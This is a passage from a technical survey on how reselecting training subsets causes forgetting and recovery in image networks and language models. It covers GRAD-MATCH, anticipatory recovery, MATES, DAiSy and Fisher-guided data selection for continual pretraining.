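Limiting example weights makes each new subset less disruptive for as long as it is used, whereas fading from the old subset to the new helps only at the start. GRAD-MATCH limits the weights γ with the penalty λ‖γ‖². Suppose ten images with identical gradients represent a hundred images. Weights of 1 on nine images and 91 on the last match the full gradient exactly, and so do weights of 10 on each. The penalty is 8,290λ in the first case and 1,000λ in the second, so it favors equal weights.

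When the gradients differ, more even weights usually make the match worse. Killamsetty and colleagues found that accuracy fell when λ was too large. They also tried selecting whole mini-batches and giving each one a single weight, which prevents one image from dominating the others in its batch. This version was about as accurate and took roughly half as long to select a subset.

Averaging scores over time addresses a different problem, in which images move in and out of the subset because the network keeps learning and forgetting them. For example, under a rule that selects images with high losses, an image's loss might fall to 0.1 while it is in the subset and rise to 2.0 while it is outside.

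Raju and colleagues used the score 0.8 × current loss + 0.2 × previous score. For this image, the score would swing between 0.42 and 1.68. Swapping the two weights would narrow the swing to between 0.94 and 1.16, but the score would then respond more slowly to a newly forgotten image. Even this light averaging kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 reasonable when they discarded 80 per cent of the data. Without it, accuracy dropped sharply once they discarded more than half. Smoothing the gradients and curvature likewise improved AdaCore's accuracy.

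Averaging made less difference in *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling* (Cheng, Li and Bian, 2025). Their method draws a large random batch at each step and trains on a quarter of it, favouring images with high scores. The score combines an average of past losses with the latest change in loss. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the method reached 81.1 per cent accuracy, the same as full training, while selection by current loss alone reached 80.5. Averaging helped by itself, and responding to recent changes in loss helped more. The smaller benefit makes sense because every image can be selected each time it appears in a large batch, so a score that is low by chance does not exclude it for ten epochs.

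## Language models trained on repeated or reselected text

Most of the evidence so far comes from small image networks that train on each picture dozens of times. Language models train on most of their text only once, so they have less chance to fit any part of it closely. They still forget text when the training data change, and in some experiments they recover it without training on it again.

### Documents in a fixed, repeating order

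In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on 100 news articles. They cut each article to 256 tokens and took ten steps of plain gradient descent on it before moving on to the next. They went through the articles five times in the same order.

On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as training moved on, peaked around the 60th article, and then fell. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The other articles followed the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues call anticipatory recovery. They measure it with a recovery score:

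(highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous training on it)

If the loss on an article is 0.5 just after the model trains on it, rises to 2.5, and then falls to 1.3 before the model trains on it again, the score is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6.

Anticipatory recovery requires the articles to come in a fixed order. When the researchers reshuffled them on each pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until the model trained on it again. In linear regression, the error on an old subset also rose and then fell, but that recovery didn't require a fixed order.

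The articles just before the returning one seem to matter most for recovery. With 25 articles, some recovery remained when only the first and last kept their places and the rest changed order on every pass. Recovery also occurred when 20 to 100 new articles followed a fixed sequence of 20, but only from the second article onwards.

Yang and colleagues tested models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights and found that recovery grew with scale, increasing sharply between 160 and 410 million. Recovery appeared with every sequence length they tried, from 10 to 200 articles, and was generally stronger with more steps per article. With a single step per article, the models showed no recovery at the usual learning rate and recovered only slightly at ten times that rate. Two image classifiers trained on 25 batches of 32 photographs also showed recovery.

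A fixed order also lowered the loss on whichever article came next. The table gives the average over the second to fifth passes.

| Loss on the next article | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed order | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| Reshuffled on each pass | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.79 |

The proposed explanation is that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles similarly. Training on an article lowered the loss on the one before it nearly as much as on the one after it, so the model was not simply learning what comes next. A toy model shows how this could happen. Each document i is a vector x_i, a slowly changing matrix P gives it a position Px_i, and a fast-changing vector w has to match that position. The loss is ½‖Px_i − w‖². Training on document i has two parts:

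1. P changes slightly, which moves Px_i towards w.
2. w jumps to Px_i.

Before the first part, w is still at the previous document's position, so each document moves towards its predecessor. Over many passes, the positions form a ring in the order of training. The distance from w to the first document then grows until about halfway round the ring, then shrinks. The output weights of Pythia-1B traced a similar path, a helix with one turn per pass. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model does not explain why language models show the effect more strongly than image classifiers.

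*Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?*, an ICML 2026 paper, extends the finding to pretraining on text whose classes appear in a predictable order, with several training steps on each class before the next. Models anticipated the next class, even when it depended on the previous two. The paper links this to a pressure that aligns the gradients of consecutive classes.

Subset reselection is rarely regular enough to produce anticipatory recovery, because a selection rule brings examples back at irregular intervals and alongside different examples. Anticipatory recovery is therefore unlikely to explain the recoveries in the image experiments.

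### Facts that come back without repetition

Recovery can also occur when the old text never returns. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented biographies until it could recall every fact, then trained it only on biographies of new people. They had split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, in half, using the first half for people in group A and the second for people in group B.

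When all the new people had answers from the second half, recall of group A collapsed before the model had learnt the new facts. It partly recovered as training on those facts continued, then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without a collapse.

The collapse comes from what the facts have in common. The biographies use shared templates, such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]", so part of the model's internal representation is the same for every person. In a simplified two-layer model, the representation h of an old fact initially moves according to

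rate of change of h ≈ −α × (average error gradient on the new facts)

where α measures how much the inputs share. All the old representations move together, towards the answers that are now common. Suppose the model scores the correct old answer, Boston, at 8, another first-half city at 5, and a second-half city at 4. If the shift adds 6 to every second-half answer, the model gets the question wrong, but Boston still beats the other first-half city. Removing the shift restores the answer.

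Training itself removes much of the shift because the network normalises its representations to a fixed length. The larger the shared part of a representation, the smaller the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Learning the new facts individually requires a larger distinguishing part, so the shift shrinks once the model begins to do this. In the two-layer model without normalisation, recall never recovered. The slow decline comes instead from small changes to individual facts that build up throughout training.

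Palit and colleagues checked this by subtracting the average change in the transformer's output scores on the old facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When they varied the learning rate and batch size, the number of steps to the lowest point changed by a factor of three, but the model had always learnt about the same share of the new facts by then. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper.

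They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. When the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered, but when the new facts matched real products to their manufacturers, it never recovered. Palit and colleagues explain that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. Subtracting the largest direction from each matrix's weight update restored recall of most old facts in both cases, so the model still stored most of them. The experiment used only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways.

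Accuracy on image networks fell suddenly when researchers added the second half of CIFAR-10 to the first. If image networks behaved like these language models, replacing one random subset with another would cause slow forgetting, because both subsets contain every class. A shift towards newly common answers therefore can't be the whole explanation for the sudden drop, although a few heavily weighted images could briefly cause such a shift.

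### Choosing text in stages

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, apply subset reselection to the pretraining of language models. Their method chooses new text every 10,000 steps:

1. Train the model on random text for the first 10,000 steps.
2. Take a sample of documents. For each one, train the current model on it for a single step and measure how much the loss falls on a reference task.
3. Train a small language model, BERT-base, to predict this improvement from a document's text.
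4. Score the whole training pool with BERT-base, and draw 20 per cent of it at random, favouring high scores.
5. Train on the chosen text once, then return to step 2.

The derivation of step 2 starts from a formula containing the inverse Hessian, but the method only compares losses before and after one step, so it never estimates curvature.

Yu and colleagues pretrained two models on 25 billion tokens and tested them on nine sets of questions.

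| | Random text (%) | MATES (%) | Extra computation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million weights | 44.5 | 45.8 | 28 |
| 1 billion weights | 46.4 | 47.5 | 13 |

The standard errors for the nine tests suggest that each average is uncertain by about half a point, so the gains are roughly twice the uncertainty of the difference. *BLISS* (2025) retested the smaller model's published weights and got 45.7 per cent, which confirms the measurement but does not show that repeating the training would give the same result.

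Later methods differ in how often they adjust the training data to the model. *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) divides training into five stages, and *TiKMiX* (2025) changes the proportions of different kinds of text between stages. *OPUS* (2026) selects from a buffer of candidates at every step.

*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) also selects documents at every step, but without running the candidates through the language model. It scores a document by how well its gradient aligns with the gradient on a target set, after scaling by Adam's running average of squared gradients. Fan and Jaggi obtain these scores during ordinary training for the documents it uses, and train a linear model to predict them for other documents. The method adds about 5.6 per cent to the computation.

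In tests on models with 124 million and 720 million weights, DAiSy outperformed a version of MATES that reselected text every 32,000 steps. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a shorter interval, because the two methods also score text differently.

The main results for MATES and DAiSy are accuracy on questions and, for DAiSy, loss on text from the question sets. Neither measure shows whether a model got worse on text that its selector had stopped choosing. Both methods select text for its effect on a target, so accuracy on the target could rise while the model forgets other material.

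Some forgetting occurs in pretraining even without reselection. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tracked the loss on a million tokens of unseen text in five runs and found that the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, consistently across the runs. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) questions whether perplexity, a measure based on average loss, detects forgetting well, and proposes testing the model's memory for entities instead.

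Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer a more direct way to measure retention. They compute a finished model's loss on every training batch and plot the losses in training order. If the model retained all batches equally well, the curve would be flat. They found that placing high-quality text at the curve's low points significantly improved performance in models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. Such a curve could show whether a model trained with MATES had forgotten text from early stages, but it would miss any brief forgetting after each reselection because it is computed only on the finished model.

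### Choosing text by Fisher information

Continual pretraining trains an existing language model further on a new kind of text. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature, measured by Fisher information, to choose training documents so that a model learns medicine without forgetting general knowledge. EWC uses Fisher information to penalise changes to important weights instead.

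The researchers first use general text to estimate a Fisher value F_i for each trainable weight. They then turn each medical document's gradient g into two vectors:

anchor: √F_i × g_i

frontier: g_i / √F_i

The anchor vector emphasises weights that matter for general text, and the frontier vector emphasises weights that matter little. The method looks for a set of documents S that maximises

log det(I + βΣ aaᵀ) + α log det(I + γΣ bbᵀ)

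where a and b are the anchor and frontier vectors of each document in S, I is the identity matrix, and α, β and γ are settings. The determinants are large when the vectors are long and point in different directions. With β = 1, two anchor vectors of length 1 give a determinant of 4 if they are at right angles and 3 if they are identical. This objective is submodular, meaning that a document adds less if the set already contains similar ones. The method can therefore choose documents in one pass with a guarantee on the quality of the set.

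Zhao and colleagues trained TinyLlama-1.1B on 4 billion tokens and Llama-3.1-8B on 10 billion. New learning is the average gain on medical questions, and forgetting is the average drop on general tests, both in percentage points.

| | TinyLlama, new learning | TinyLlama, forgetting | Llama, new learning | Llama, forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random medical text | +0.2 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 2.5 |
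| Lowest perplexity | −0.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Highest perplexity | +1.3 | 5.2 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| EWC | −0.4 | 1.4 | – | – |
| Replay of general text | −2.6 | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| Fisher-guided | +5.5 | 0.4 | +4.4 | 0.1 |

Average forgetting was low partly because gains and losses on individual tests offset each other. TinyLlama's accuracy fell by 3.1 points on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but rose by 2.7 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without LAMBADA, the Fisher-guided method still forgot least, with an average fall of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.9 for EWC and 2.2 for replay. Replay had forgotten less than EWC when LAMBADA was included.

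The paper also compares selection with and without curvature. All the versions below used TinyLlama and the same selection algorithm.

| | New learning | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both terms | +5.5 | 0.4 |
| No anchor term | +4.2 | 5.0 |
| No frontier term | +0.8 | 0.5 |
| All Fisher values set to 1 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Raw gradients | +2.0 | 2.0 |

The last two versions select by gradients alone, apart from a rescaling with Adam's statistics that every version shares. They learnt less and forgot more. SPICE, another method that looks for varied gradients without weighting them by Fisher values, gained 3.6 points and lost 2.6 to forgetting. The advantage over SPICE in new learning is uncertain because the two medical tests have margins of error of about 2 and 4 points, but the difference in forgetting is clearer.

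This is more direct evidence for curvature-aware selection than the AdaCore experiments provide. Zhao and colleagues measure curvature on the text the model should retain, whereas AdaCore measures it on the data the network is learning. In linear regression, too, only the old subset's curvature protected the old subset. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the text once, before the main training, so their results don't show what would happen if the subset changed repeatedly.

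Why the anchor term reduces forgetting is also unclear. EWC discourages movement along directions that matter for general text, but the anchor term favors documents with large gradients in those directions. The term also doesn't distinguish a gradient from its opposite, since aaᵀ is the same for a and −a, even though one might improve the model's general knowledge and the other damage it. One possible explanation is that medical documents with large anchor vectors resemble general text, so training on them works partly as replay.

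### How much old text to mix in

Łapacz and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that a sudden drop also occurs in continual pretraining. Mixing in old text reduces lasting forgetting, but leaves less of a fixed training budget for new text. When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of general text from 0 to 50 per cent, both forgetting and new learning fell steadily.

The training loss was a poor guide to how much general text to include. It ended near 2.10 with no general text, 1.68 with 30 per cent and 1.47 with 50 per cent, because the model already predicted general text well. A lower loss in a mixed run may therefore only mean that the mixture is easier to predict.

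Zhao and colleagues report that training on a billion selected tokens produced more new learning (+3.0 against −2.0) and less forgetting (0.6 against 0.8) than training on 10 billion tokens with 30 per cent replay. Their method took 69 GPU-hours, including selection, and replay took 271. Replay's poor result can't be fully explained by the replayed text diluting the medical text. The replay run contained 7 billion medical tokens, more than the 4 billion in the random-text run, yet the model scored lower on medical questions than it had before any medical training. Some other feature of the replay run, or noise in two small tests, must have contributed, so the comparison may understate what replay can do.

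Other results suggest that a small share can be enough. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* handled switches to other English text and to German by replaying a small fraction of the old text and raising the learning rate, then lowering it again. The share needed probably depends on how much the new text differs from the old, so neither paper supports a universal ratio.

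### From many epochs to a single pass

The image results with long intervals probably overstate the sudden drops in ordinary pretraining. A MATES subset lasts 10,000 steps, compared with 400 in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the model sees each document once (R = 1) instead of 20 times. The drop with replay depends partly on how closely the network has fitted its old data, and a single pass over billions of tokens fits most text only loosely. Anticipatory recovery also did not appear with one ordinary step per article, which suggests that some of these effects depend on close fitting.

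In another respect, staged selection could cause more forgetting than training on random image subsets. Random subsets have the same distribution, so training on one helps with the others. A selector that favours text useful for science questions may choose little fiction for several stages, and the model's loss on fiction could rise even though the model never fitted any novel closely. This resembles a gradual change of task, so the experiments on continual pretraining are a better guide than those on CIFAR-10.

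Fine-tuning is closer to the image experiments because developers often train on a small set of examples several times. If they also reselect those examples between epochs, close fitting, uneven weights and abrupt changes could occur together, as they did with CRAIG.

The missing experiment for pretraining would be fairly simple. At each reselection, researchers could set aside samples of the text the model had just trained on and of similar text it had never seen, then measure the loss on both every hundred steps. A rise only on the trained text would mean that the model was forgetting particular documents, while a rise on both would point to a loss of skill with that kind of text. A second run with random reselection at the same steps would separate the effect of the selector from the effect of changing the data.
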